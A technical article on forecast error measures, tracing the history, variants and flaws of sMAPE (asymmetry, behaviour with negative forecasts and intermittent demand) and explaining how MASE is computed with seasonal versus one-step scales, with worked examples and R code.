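Many denominators, such as the larger of the actual and forecast values, would keep a percentage error unit-free and finite when one of those values is zero. Kreinovich and colleagues asked why the denominator should be the mean and derived an answer for non-negative values. They treat the actual value x and the forecast y as two approximations of an unknown true value v, since measurements also contain errors. A number approximates v with relative accuracy ε if it lies between v(1 − ε) and v(1 + ε). The distance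 between x and y is then the smallest ε for which both approximate the same v with that accuracy.

Suppose x is the smaller of the two. The smaller number must not fall below v(1 − ε), and the larger must not rise above v(1 + ε). Rearranging both conditions for v gives

$$\frac{y}{1+\varepsilon} \le v \le \frac{x}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Such a v exists only if the left side is no larger than the right, which means y(1 − ε) ≤ x(1 + ε), or y − x ≤ ε(x + y). The smallest possible ε is therefore

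$$\varepsilon = \frac{|x-y|}{x+y}.$$

For 100 and 150 this gives 50/250, or 20%.

The value v is then 125, since 100 is 20% below 125 and 150 is 20% above it. In general, ε is smallest when v is the mean of x and y, which is why the mean appears in the denominator. The sMAPE error is 2ε because it is the whole gap between x and y as a share of that mean.

This is a good argument for the formula when measurement error is about as large as forecast error, but in most business series measurement error is much smaller. A firm knows last quarter's sales almost exactly, so there is little reason to treat the actual value and the forecast alike.

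Kreinovich and colleagues also conclude, incorrectly, that the single value closest to two different forecasts by this measure is their geometric mean. For forecasts of 100 and 150, the geometric mean is about 122.5, and its distances from the two add up to 20.2%, while choosing either forecast gives a total of 20%. The derivative of the total distance is zero at the geometric mean, but the point is a maximum. Their derivation of the sMAPE formula does not depend on this result.

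### Four versions of the formula

Armstrong proposed the measure before it was called sMAPE, as an "adjusted MAPE" in his book *Long-Range Forecasting* (1985). He also wanted to remove the asymmetry, and divided by the sum of actual and forecast without taking absolute values. Flores (1986), in *A pragmatic view of accuracy measurement in forecasting*, was concerned with zeros and near-zeros in real data and used a version exactly half as large. In 1993 Makridakis took the absolute value of the sum and introduced the name "symmetric MAPE". Makridakis and Hibon dropped the absolute value for M3, and López, Pérez and Moreno (2011) reproduce the formula in that form in *Forecasting Performance and M-Competition. Does the accuracy measure matter?* In a 2004 working paper, Chen and Yang took the absolute values of actual and forecast separately before adding them.

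Hyndman, who traced this history on Hyndsight, says that neither Makridakis nor the M3 article credited Armstrong. Armstrong and Collopy mention the adjusted MAPE near the end of their 1992 article, among the measures they had not tested, although Hyndman writes that the article does not refer to it.

The last three columns below show the error in percent for an actual value of 100 and three different forecasts:

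| Denominator | Error for one period | True range | ŷ = 150 | ŷ = −50 | ŷ = −150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum (Armstrong, M3) | $200\,\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert/(y+\hat{y})$ | any value | 40 | 600 | −1,000 |
| Plain sum, halved (Flores) | $100\,\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert/(y+\hat{y})$ | any value | 20 | 300 | −500 |
| Absolute value of the sum (Makridakis) | $200\,\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert/\lvert y+\hat{y}\rvert$ | 0 upwards, no limit | 40 | 600 | 1,000 |
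| Sum of absolute values (Chen and Yang) | $200\,\lvert y-\hat{y}\rvert/(\lvert y\rvert+\lvert\hat{y}\rvert)$ | 0 to 200 | 40 | 200 | 200 |

When actual and forecast are both positive, y + ŷ, |y + ŷ| and |y| + |ŷ| are equal, so every version except the halved one gives the same result. With negative values, the versions can differ greatly. A forecast of −150 is the worst of the three, but the plain sum gives it an error of −1,000%. That would lower the method's average error and make the method look better.

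Several of the published ranges do not hold in general. Armstrong gave 0 to 200, Flores an upper limit of 100, and Makridakis and Hibon −200 to 200. When the denominator is a plain sum, it can be arbitrarily close to zero, whether positive or negative, so the error has no upper or lower limit. Chen and Yang correctly gave 0 to 2 for their version, which omits the multiplication by 100.

Most recent work uses the sum of absolute values. Cerqueira et al. give it as the M4 formula, and *Fast Gibbs sampling for the local and global trend Bayesian exponential smoothing* (2024) applies it to M3. The *SMAPE* documentation for the Python library permetrics attributes this version to Armstrong and to M3, which contradicts Hyndman's account. The library offers four variants, so users need to check which one they are calling.

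### A worked calculation

For a test part of h positive values, the formula is

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{h}\sum_{t=1}^{h}\frac{|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{(y_t+\hat{y}_t)/2}.$$

Here it is for the seasonal naive forecast of the sales series:

| Year 3 | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual (y) | 48 | 70 | 95 | 60 |
| Forecast (ŷ) | 44 | 66 | 88 | 54 |
| Absolute error | 4 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean of actual and forecast | 46 | 68 | 91.5 | 57 |
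| Error as a percentage of that mean | 8.70 | 5.88 | 7.65 | 10.53 |

The four percentages add up to 32.75, so their average, the sMAPE, is 8.2. The MAPE of the same forecast is 7.9. sMAPE is higher here because every forecast is too low, which makes the mean of actual and forecast smaller than the actual value. For the plain naive forecast of 54, sMAPE is 25.8 and MAPE is 22.1.

In R, the version with the sum of absolute values takes a few lines:

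```r
smape <- function(y, f) {
  e <- 200 * abs(y - f) / (abs(y) + abs(f))
  e[y == 0 & f == 0] <- 0                     # exact forecast of zero
  mean(e)
}

smape(c(48, 70, 95, 60), c(44, 66, 88, 54))   # 8.19
smape(c(48, 70, 95, 60), rep(54, 4))          # 25.78
```

### Scale, zeros and negative forecasts

A paper that reports sMAPE should state whether its scale runs from 0 to 200, as in M3, or from 0 to 100. On the smaller scale, the seasonal naive forecast above would score 4.1 instead of 8.2. The Theta method's published sMAPE is 13.01. A new method that scores 7 on the smaller scale would seem almost twice as accurate as Theta, but it is less accurate, because its score on the M3 scale is 14.

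If the actual and forecast are both zero, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The R function above counts this as no error, since the forecast was exactly right. Another program may skip the period or return no score. This never happens in M3, but on intermittent series the choice of treatment can change the average considerably.

Negative forecasts did occur in M3. Some methods can produce them even for a quantity that is always positive, a problem that Akram and Hyndman (2008), in *Exponential smoothing and non-negative data*, address. Hyndman points out on Hyndsight that such forecasts make the choice between the versions important. Since the organisers replaced negative forecasts with zero, each of them has an error of 200%, whichever of the three unhalved versions one uses. (Hyndman's recalculated scores differ from the published ones with every version of the formula.)

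If the denominator uses the sum of absolute values, replacing negative forecasts with zero doesn't change sMAPE on M3. For a positive actual value y and a forecast of −a, the absolute error and the sum of absolute values are both y + a, so every negative forecast gives 200%, as a forecast of zero does. The replacement does change the absolute error, which MASE uses. For an actual value of 100 and a forecast of −50, the error falls from 150 to 100. Anyone who also computes MASE should therefore replace the negative forecasts first, so that both measures are computed on the same forecasts.

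## Where sMAPE gives misleading scores

Swapping the actual value and the forecast doesn't change sMAPE, but sMAPE gives different scores to two forecasts that miss the same actual value by the same amount, one too high and one too low. This difference grows as the errors get larger.

### High and low forecasts of the same actual value

The forecasts below are all for an actual value of 100:

| Absolute error | High forecast | Its sMAPE | Low forecast | Its sMAPE | MAPE of either |
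|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 9.5 | 90 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 50 | 150 | 40.0 | 50 | 66.7 | 50 |
| 90 | 190 | 62.1 | 10 | 163.6 | 90 |
| 100 | 200 | 66.7 | 0 | 200.0 | 100 |

sMAPE gives a low forecast a higher score than a high forecast with the same absolute error because the forecast is part of the denominator. If the error is a fraction d of the actual value, the low forecast's score is (2 + d)/(2 − d) times the high forecast's. That factor is about 1.1 for an error of 10% and 3 for an error of 100%.

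Goodwin and Lawton (1999), in *On the asymmetry of the symmetric MAPE*, called sMAPE "far from symmetric", particularly for large errors, a year before the M3 results appeared. Anne Koehler made the same point in a 2001 commentary on M3, apparently independently, since according to Hyndsight she did not cite them.

A forecast can even have a better sMAPE than one closer to the actual value. When the actual value is 100, a forecast of 160 has an sMAPE of 46.2 and a forecast of 60 has an sMAPE of 50.0, although the first is off by 60 and the second by only 40. The effect is smaller on the sales series, where the errors are smaller. The seasonal naive forecasts, all too low, had an sMAPE of 8.2. Forecasts that are too high by the same amounts (52, 74, 102 and 66) have an sMAPE of 7.5. Both sets have a MAPE of 7.9.

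The "symmetric" in sMAPE's name still misleads people, because the measure penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If demand is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 and a forecast of 150 scores 40. Yet *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023), a survey, describes sMAPE's denominator as balancing the penalty between over-prediction and under-prediction, and recommends the measure for stock control and electricity demand, where both mistakes are costly. A power company that chose sMAPE for its balance would be treating under-prediction as much the worse mistake.

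Hyndman sees little use in arguing about symmetry. He writes on Hyndsight that whether symmetry matters, and whether to work on a percentage or an absolute scale, "depends entirely on the problem". Patrick Bower's 2025 opinion piece in Foresight, a journal for practising forecasters, is titled "The Mythical Influence of Metric Asymmetry". Hyndman is right that a shop which loses more from empty shelves than from leftover stock has no reason to want symmetry. But its costs are unlikely to follow the factor (2 + d)/(2 − d), so sMAPE would suit it only by luck. The M3 series also come with no information about what a wrong forecast would cost.

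### The ratio form

sMAPE is symmetric in the sense that forecasts too high or too low by the same factor get the same score. For an actual value of 100, forecasts of 50 and 200 both score 66.7, because each is off by a factor of two.

This holds for all positive values. Let r = ŷ/y be the ratio of forecast to actual. Dividing the top and bottom of the sMAPE term by y gives

$$200\,\frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{y+\hat{y}} = 200\,\frac{|r-1|}{r+1}.$$

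Now write r as $e^u$, so that u = ln(ŷ/y), and multiply the top and bottom by $e^{-u/2}$:

$$200\,\frac{|e^{u/2}-e^{-u/2}|}{e^{u/2}+e^{-u/2}} = 200\tanh\!\left(\frac{|\ln(\hat{y}/y)|}{2}\right).$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises almost in a straight line from 0 and then levels off towards 1. The score therefore depends only on the ratio, it is the same for r and 1/r, and it flattens out as it approaches 200. The table compares it with 100 times the logarithm of the ratio, the quantity behind the measure that Tofallis recommends:

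| Forecast too high or too low by a factor of | sMAPE | 100 × logarithm of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1.5 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 109.9 |
| 10 | 163.6 | 230.3 |
| 100 | 196.0 | 460.5 |

For errors of up to about 50%, sMAPE is close to the ordinary percentage error. As a forecast rises further above the actual value, sMAPE increases more and more slowly. Raising a forecast from ten times the actual value to a hundred times adds 32 points, less than the 40 points added by raising it from the actual value to 1.5 times that value.

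Under sMAPE, the worst possible low forecast (zero) scores 200, and the score of an ever higher forecast approaches 200 too. Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, in *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (2017), use this to explain what Armstrong had been trying to fix. sMAPE gives low and high forecasts the same limit on their scores, even though forecasts can go no lower than zero but can be arbitrarily high. Chen and colleagues add that it is more natural to compare forecasts the same distance above and below the actual value, and on that comparison the critics are right.

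sMAPE has an upper limit, so a few very inaccurate forecasts cannot dominate the average. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know how a method usually performs. But the limit also means that a forecast a hundred times too high scores only a little worse than one ten times too high, even though a firm that relied on it would order far more excess stock.

### Negative forecasts

The ratio form needs positive values. With a negative forecast, the result depends on where the formula takes absolute values. Here are the scores for an actual value of 100 under two of the versions in use:

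| Forecast | Absolute error | Absolute value of the sum (Makridakis, 1993) | Sum of absolute values (Chen and Yang) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| −50 | 150 | 600 | 200 |
| −90 | 190 | 3,800 | 200 |
| −150 | 250 | 1,000 | 200 |
| −300 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| −1,000 | 1,100 | 244 | 200 |

When the denominator is the absolute value of the sum of the actual and forecast values, a forecast of −300 scores better than one of −50, although it is much further from the actual value of 100. The score rises without limit as the forecast nears −100, where the denominator is zero, and falls back towards 200 as the forecast drops further below −100. Goodwin and Lawton warned that the relationship between sMAPE and the absolute error can be non-monotonic, meaning that sMAPE can fall as the error grows.

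Using the sum of absolute values in the denominator prevents this, but every negative forecast of a positive value then scores 200, so a researcher tuning a model can't tell from the score whether a negative forecast is improving.

Neither version of sMAPE gives a useful score on data that cross zero, such as temperatures in Celsius or a firm's profits. If the actual value is 0.1 and the forecast is −0.1, the version that divides by the sum of absolute values gives the maximum score of 200, even if the forecast is quite close for a series that normally ranges from −1 to 1. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) report in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that they regularly come across papers in leading AI venues with serious faults in evaluation, including some that apply MAPE to series in this range. Using sMAPE instead would not help. Researchers who standardise their series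 before training, so that each has an average of zero, should undo this before they compute MAPE or sMAPE.

### Which forecasts sMAPE rewards

The single-number forecast that scores best on average depends on the error measure, as Stephan Kolassa explains in *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts*. The mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The best forecast under MAPE is generally lower than both. For sMAPE, R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) gave the short answer "we don't know". The number that minimises expected sMAPE still has no common name, but we can infer a good deal about where it lies from the measure's ratio form.

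Take a series whose next value is equally likely to be 50 or 150:

| Forecast | sMAPE if the actual is 50 | sMAPE if the actual is 150 | Expected sMAPE | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 50.0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 66.7 | 40 | 53.3 | 50 | 2,500 |
| 150 | 100 | 0 | 50.0 | 50 | 5,000 |

On average, the absolute error is the same for all three forecasts, the squared error is clearly lowest for the middle one, and sMAPE is lower for either extreme than for the middle. This difference in sMAPE was barely visible in the earlier example with values of 100 and 150, and it grows with the gap between the possible values.

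This happens because the tanh curve flattens, so the first step away from an exact forecast adds the most error and each further step adds less. Raising the forecast from 50 loses an exact match in one case and reduces the error only slightly in the other, where the forecast is still far off. A forecast that is exactly right half the time and badly wrong the other half therefore scores better than one in between. A firm that wanted to plan for average sales of 100 would find either extreme less useful than a forecast of 100.

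Few real series have only two possible values, and sMAPE works much better for smoother distributions. The asymmetry also reverses when the forecast is fixed and the actual value varies. With a forecast of 100, an actual value of 110 scores 9.5 and one of 90 scores 10.5, so the forecast that is too high gets the worse score. Forecasters are in this position because they choose a forecast before they know the actual value, so sMAPE does not simply encourage high forecasts.

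Suppose the logarithms of the possible values follow a normal distribution, the usual bell curve. Because sMAPE depends only on the size of the difference between two logarithms, the best forecast lies at the centre of that curve, which is the median. With a median of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale, about two thirds of the values lie between 61 and 165. The best forecast under each measure is then:

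| Measure | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| MAPE | 78 |
| sMAPE | 100 |
| Mean absolute error | 100 |
| Mean squared error | 113 |

As Makridakis intended, changing the denominator removed MAPE's strong bias towards low forecasts for data of this kind, without creating an equally strong bias towards high ones.

### Zeros and intermittent series

sMAPE gives a score even when the actual value is zero, but Kolassa (2026) argues in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error* that it is still unsuitable for intermittent series, such as the monthly sales of a spare part, and gives three main reasons.

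When the actual value is zero, sMAPE gives every positive forecast the same score. The absolute error and the sum of actual and forecast both equal the forecast, so the result is always 200 (Kolassa writes 2, without the multiplication by 100). If a shop sells nothing, a forecast of 1 and a forecast of 1,000 score the same. A forecast of exactly zero avoids this score only in software that counts it as no error, such as permetrics. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that, in effect, a method has to predict exact zeros to do well on such a series.

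Kolassa also shows that when the actual values are counts, the forecast with the lowest expected sMAPE is always a whole number. Between two neighbouring whole numbers above zero, the expected score bulges upwards on the logarithmic scale, as it did between 50 and 150, so its lowest point is at one of the ends. For a forecast between 0 and 1, the score is always 200 if sales are zero, and for any other outcome it improves as the forecast rises towards 1. The best forecast is therefore either exactly 0 or at least 1. But a planner working out how many units of a part to order over a year needs its average monthly sales, which are 1.4 for a part that sells 14 units in ten months.

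The third reason is the most damaging in practice. If zeros are common enough, the best forecast is zero. Consider a part that sells five units in four months out of ten and none in the other six, so that average sales are two a month:

| Forecast | sMAPE | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 2 | 154 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 3.0 | 15 |

The correct average has the worst sMAPE of the three forecasts, nearly twice that of the zero forecast, which would lead the firm never to stock the part. A forecast of zero always has the lowest sMAPE when more than half of the actual values are zero, and it can have the lowest with a smaller share of zeros. For example, if sales in each period with any sales are equally likely to be 50 or 150, zero scores best once 43% of periods have no sales.

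sMAPE is not alone here. In the table, the mean absolute error also favours zero, as it does for any series in which more than half the values are zero, because the median is then zero. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) notes that researchers have cast doubt on the mean absolute error for such data, and that no measure has general acceptance. Still, sMAPE is the more misleading of the two. It puts the average forecast far behind zero, where the mean absolute error puts it slightly behind.

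Zeros have long been a problem for accuracy measures. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler compared four simple methods on data that included lubricant sales, with exact zeros, and Disney stock returns, with zeros and negative values. Several measures were infinite or undefined. The naive forecast easily causes this because it predicts zero sales after a month with none.

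Kolassa, whose subtitle is "Unnecessary or Dangerous", concludes that forecasters should not use sMAPE. The danger is well supported for intermittent series. For series that stay well above zero, his three objections are weak, and the main remaining argument is that sMAPE is unnecessary. Hyndman takes a similar view on Hyndsight. He prefers MAPE where it makes sense, or MASE, and sees little point in sMAPE except for easily comparing a new method with the published M3 results. He adds that even this comparison doesn't require sMAPE, because anyone can recalculate the competitors' scores with another measure from their stored forecasts.

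### Modified versions of sMAPE

Several researchers have tried to fix sMAPE by adding a term to the denominator. Chen and Yang did this in a 2004 working paper and called the result msMAPE. According to Chen and colleagues, the added term stops zeros from inflating the score but does not change the asymmetry.

*Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* (2026) uses another version of sMAPE, taken from earlier work, because ordinary sMAPE was unstable on its two datasets, which both have values close to zero. This version uses a constant of 0.1 to keep the denominator away from zero.

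Adding a fixed constant to the denominator makes the score depend on the units of the data. Suppose the denominator is the mean of actual and forecast plus 0.1. An actual value of 2 and a forecast of 1 score 62.5, close to the usual 66.7. If the same sales are recorded in thousands, as 0.002 and 0.001, the score falls to 1.0. Percentages were used so that scores would not depend on units, so anyone who reports such a version has to give both the constant and the units.

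In 2025 Foresight published a special feature called "Revisiting Symmetric MAPE", which Hyndman opened with the history of the competing formulas. Slawek Smyl (2025), who had won the M4 competition, then proposed a new version for non-negative data in *Sparse-Proof sMAPE*, meant to work on both sparse series and series with large values. He also abbreviated it to msMAPE, so "msMAPE" in a paper may mean either his measure or Chen and Yang's. Kolassa (2025) commented on the proposal in *Know Your Errors!* and called on forecasters to use simulation to find out how any error measure behaves in a variety of situations.

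His advice is easy to follow. The lines below use the `smape` function from the previous section to find the best constant forecast for a product with average sales of 0.8 a month:

```r
set.seed(1)
y <- rpois(100000, lambda = 0.8)            # simulated monthly sales
f <- seq(0, 4, by = 0.1)                    # forecasts to try
score <- sapply(f, function(v) smape(y, v))

f[which.min(score)]                         # 1
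smape(y, 0)                                 # about 110
smape(y, 0.8)                               # about 116
smape(y, 1)                                 # about 104
```

The simulated sales follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts. Forecasting the true average of 0.8 scores worse than forecasting either 0 or 1. When average sales are below about 0.76, the best forecast is zero. Rerunning the simulation with a modified `smape` shows whether the modification fixes the problem, which is hard to tell from the formula alone.

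Chen and colleagues proposed a more thorough change. They took the forecast out of the denominator and put in the error of a benchmark method, e*, for the same period:

$$\text{BRAE}_t = \frac{|e_t|}{|e_t|+|e^*_t|}.$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1 and is 0.5 when the two errors are equal, including when both are zero. UMBRAE is M/(1 − M), where M is the average of the terms. A UMBRAE of 1 means the forecast is roughly as accurate as the benchmark, and lower is better. On the sales series, with the plain naive forecast as the benchmark, the four terms for the seasonal naive forecast are 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.50. Their average is 0.31 and the UMBRAE is 0.45.

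This removes the asymmetry, because the direction of an error no longer matters. But the terms still flatten out as the error grows, and the reward for extreme forecasts becomes much stronger. With the values of 50 and 150 again, and a benchmark that always forecasts 100, a method that also forecasts 100 has a UMBRAE of 1. A method that always forecasts 50 is exactly right half the time and off by 100 the other half. Its terms are 0 and 0.67, so its UMBRAE is 0.5. It appears to be twice as accurate as the benchmark, although both have a mean absolute error of 50.

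### Effects on M3 scores

M3's actual values are all positive, and negative forecasts count as zero, so M3 avoids both the problem with intermittent series and scores that fall as the error grows. Kolassa's point about whole numbers matters little in practice when sales run into the hundreds or thousands.

The asymmetry has a moderate effect on M3 scores. An error of 13% of the actual value, which is roughly Theta's average, scores 12.2 if the forecast is too high and 13.9 if it is too low. A method that nearly always forecasts too low can therefore have an sMAPE more than a point higher than an equally accurate method that nearly always forecasts too high. Most methods make errors in both directions, which reduces the gap. A method without a trend, such as Naive2, is the most likely to be penalized on growing series, because it tends to forecast too low on all of them. MAPE does not have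 this asymmetry, so calculating it as well is a simple check.

sMAPE is even more misleading on steeply declining series. Suppose sales fall from 100 to 20 over the test period. A trend method that extends the decline too far and forecasts zero for the last period is off by 20 and scores 200. The naive forecast of 100 is off by 80 but gets a much better score of 133. Replacing a negative forecast with zero has the same result, so sMAPE on M3 gives methods that damp their trends an advantage beyond their gain in absolute accuracy.

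sMAPE's upper limit favours methods that occasionally fail badly. If an automatic procedure's final forecast is ten times the actual value for 20 of the 645 yearly series, those 20 forecasts add about 4.7 percentage points to its MAPE over all 3,870 yearly forecasts, but only 0.8 to its sMAPE. The smaller effect is probably an improvement for a general comparison of methods, but a user who needs to avoid such failures also needs to check the largest errors separately.

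Finally, an sMAPE does not show how difficult a series was to forecast. Chen and colleagues give an example from stock prices, in which one proposed model had a MAPE of 1.3%. (MAPE and sMAPE are almost equal for errors this small.) The price moved by only about 1.2% on an average day, so repeating the previous day's price would have been slightly more accurate. On M3's smoother series, too, even a naive forecast may have a very low sMAPE.

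## Computing MASE with the seasonal naive scale

MASE, the mean absolute scaled error, divides a method's mean absolute error on the test part of a series by the mean absolute error of a naive forecast on the training part of the same series. Hyndman and Koehler proposed it in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, six years after the M3 results appeared, and called it the best available measure.

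### Three series on which older measures fail

Hyndman and Koehler recommended against every measure that the first competition and M3 had used. Their main complaint was that these measures can be infinite or undefined on ordinary data, and they chose three real series to show it:

| Series | Awkward feature | Errors that fail |
|---|---|---|
| N0472 from M3 | the same value several times in a row | errors relative to the naive forecast |
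| Monthly log returns on Disney shares | zeros and negative values | percentage errors |
| Monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers | zeros | percentage errors |

A log return is the change in the logarithm of a share's price. Each of the three series was forecast with four simple methods: the mean of all past values, the naive forecast, single exponential smoothing and Holt's method. Both one-step forecasts within the training part and forecasts of the test part were scored. Of the measures compared, only MASE could be used on all three series.

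N0472 has no zeros, and its problem is less obvious than that of the other two. When a value repeats, the naive forecast is exactly right, so a relative error, which has the naive error as its denominator, involves a division by zero. An invented series of 20, 20, 24 and 24 shows what happens:

| Period | Actual | Naive forecast | Its error | Other forecast | Its error | Relative absolute error |
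|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 21 | −1 | infinite |
| 3 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 22 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 | 0 | undefined (0/0) |

The last column has no average. A median can still be computed with a few infinite ratios, but 0/0 cannot be ranked, so the user has to drop it or make up a value. Even comparing the naive forecast with itself, which should give exactly 1, gives 0/0 in periods 2 and 4.

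Values that almost repeat are also a problem. If the naive error is 0.01 and the other method's error is 2, the ratio is 200, and this one period outweighs dozens of others. Hyndman and Koehler point out that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance. An average of them may not converge as the number of forecasts grows, because very large ratios keep occurring.

Series N0472 is evidence against the median relative absolute error, one of M3's five measures, but not against sMAPE. The evidence against sMAPE comes from the other two series, and M3 has no zeros or negative values. The argument is therefore a good reason to want a different measure for general use, but a weaker reason to rescore M3.

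Hyndman and Koehler left rankings and "percentage better" out of their comparison. A method's rank depends on how many other methods take part, and neither measure shows how large the errors are.

Another way to avoid dividing by single errors is to divide a method's mean absolute error by the benchmark's over the same test periods. But this needs several forecasts of the same series. With only one forecast, say at a horizon of six, the ratio is an ordinary relative error again. Hyndman and Koehler solved this problem by computing the denominator from the training part of the series, which usually has enough values for a stable average, so that even a single test error has a usable score.

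### The formula and a worked example

If the training part has n values and the horizon is h, then

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{h}\displaystyle\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat{y}_t|}{\dfrac{1}{n-m}\displaystyle\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}.$$

The top is the mean absolute error on the test part. The bottom is the MASE scale, the average absolute difference between each training value and the value m periods earlier. The documentation of mlr3forecast, a forecasting package for R, has the same formula. For m = 1, the scale becomes the mean error of the one-step naive forecast:

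$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-1}|.$$

The first m values have no value m periods earlier to subtract, which leaves n − m differences. When m is the seasonal period, the shortest M3 series have 13 differences for yearly data, 12 for quarterly and 36 for monthly.

Take a quarterly series with two years of training values:

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 | |
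| Year 2 | 12 | 22 | 33 | 21 | |
| Absolute difference | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The seasonal scale is 2. If a method then misses each quarter of year 3 by 3, its MASE is 3/2 = 1.5.

The non-seasonal scale uses the absolute differences between consecutive quarters, which are 10, 10, 10, 8, 10, 11 and 12. Their mean is 71/7 = 10.14. The same forecasts now have a MASE of 3/10.14 = 0.30, which is well below 1, whereas their MASE with the seasonal scale was well above 1.

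The quarterly sales series from the earlier sections behaves in a similar way. Its seasonal scale is 5.5 and its one-step scale is 22:

| Forecast | Mean absolute error | MASE with m = 4 | MASE with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | 5.25 | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| Naive | 17.25 | 3.14 | 0.78 |

With m = 1, even the naive forecast scores below 1, although it ignores a large seasonal pattern.

In R, the calculation needs the training part as well as the actual values and forecasts:

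```r
mase <- function(y, f, train, m = 1) {
  scale <- mean(abs(diff(as.numeric(train), lag = m)))
  if (scale == 0) return(NA)           # all differences are zero
  mean(abs(y - f)) / scale
}

train <- c(10, 20, 30, 20, 12, 22, 33, 21)
y <- c(14, 25, 35, 24)                 # any test values will do
mase(y, y - 3, train, m = 4)           # 1.5
mase(y, y - 3, train, m = 1)           # 0.296

sales <- c(40, 60, 80, 50, 44, 66, 88, 54)
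mase(c(48, 70, 95, 60), c(44, 66, 88, 54), sales, m = 4)   # 0.955
```

For a series `s` from Mcomp, `frequency(s$x)` gives m. It returns 1 for the "other" series, whose seasonal period is uncertain.

### How the seasonal scale became usual

The 2006 article used m = 1 for all of M3, including the monthly and quarterly series. According to its release notes, Hyndman's R package `forecast` reported MASE by July 2007. Version 3.19, released on 22 February 2012, switched to the seasonal naive forecast to compute the scale for seasonal series. The notes don't include a reason, but the likely one is that the plain naive forecast is a poor benchmark for seasonal data, as the sales example shows. Version 5.5, released in August 2014, added the settings `d` and `D`, which let users choose ordinary or seasonal differences for the scale.

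The M4 competition of 2018 also used the seasonal form. *mase*, a help page for an R function that follows the M4 definition, gives m = 12 for monthly data and m = 4 for quarterly data. A MASE from before 2012 is therefore likely to use the one-step scale, and one calculated in the manner of M4 uses the seasonal scale. But there was no clean break, and some software still uses other settings unless the user changes them:

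- aeon, a Python library for time series, uses a seasonal period of 1 by default, whatever the data.
- The yardstick package from tidymodels, a collection of R packages for modelling, uses the naive error on the test part by default, because the function receives only the test values and the forecasts. A user who wants the original measure has to calculate the training error separately and pass it in as `mae_train`.

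The second default can give a quite different MASE. In the sales series, the one-step differences within the test part are 22, 25 and 35, with a mean of 27.3. With this mean as the scale, the seasonal naive forecast has a MASE of 0.19, compared with 0.24 on the one-step training scale and 0.95 on the seasonal one.

Tcomp, an R package with 1,311 series from a tourism forecasting competition, provides an example of unclear definitions. Its documentation compares newly calculated scores with those in the competition's 2011 article. The MAPEs of the naive forecasts match exactly, so the data must be the same, but the MASEs are slightly higher than published. Tcomp's author used the default settings of the forecast package and could not explain the difference. The new 2012 definition may explain some of it, but not any difference in the yearly scores, because m is 1 for yearly data under both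 definitions.

### What m does to scores and rankings

In both examples above, the seasonal scale is smaller than the one-step scale, because a stable seasonal pattern makes the same quarter of last year a better guide than the previous quarter. On series without such a pattern, the seasonal scale is usually the larger of the two:

| Type of series | Seasonal scale divided by one-step scale | Quarterly | Monthly |
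|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, stable seasonal pattern | below 1 | 0.20 in the worked example | depends on the pattern |
| Random walk | √m | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Steady rise by the same amount each period | m | 4 | 12 |

A random walk is a series in which each change is random and independent of earlier ones. If the changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero, the average absolute change over m periods is √m times the average over one. Switching to the seasonal scale therefore tends to lower a method's MASE on such a series, though it can raise it on others.

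For a single series, m has no effect on the ranking of methods, since it divides all their errors by the same number. For an average over several series, it can. Suppose that methods A and B forecast the series from the worked example and another quarterly series that rises by 2 every quarter:

| Series | Error of A | Error of B | Scale with m = 4 | Scale with m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10.14 |
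| Rising | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 |

B has the lower average MASE with m = 4 (0.88, against 1.00 for A), but A has the lower average with m = 1 (1.15, against 1.60 for B). The ranking changes because the seasonal scale gives more weight to errors on the seasonal series, where B does well, and less to errors on the rising one. Since m is part of the definition of MASE, a paper that reports an average MASE needs to state it.

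### Reading values above and below 1

A MASE of 1 means that the forecast's errors on the test part are, on average, as large as the naive forecast's errors were on the training part. The naive forecast may do much better or worse on the test part than it did on the training part. The common description of a MASE below 1 as better than the naive baseline, which the mlr3forecast documentation uses, can therefore mislead.

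In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of their textbook, Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn that a model's errors on its own training data don't reliably indicate its future errors. The naive forecast avoids the usual form of this problem because it has no parameters to fit, so each of its training errors comes from a forecast that someone could have made at the time. However, with m = 1, the scale measures errors one step ahead, while M3's horizons go up to 18 steps, and errors usually grow with the horizon.

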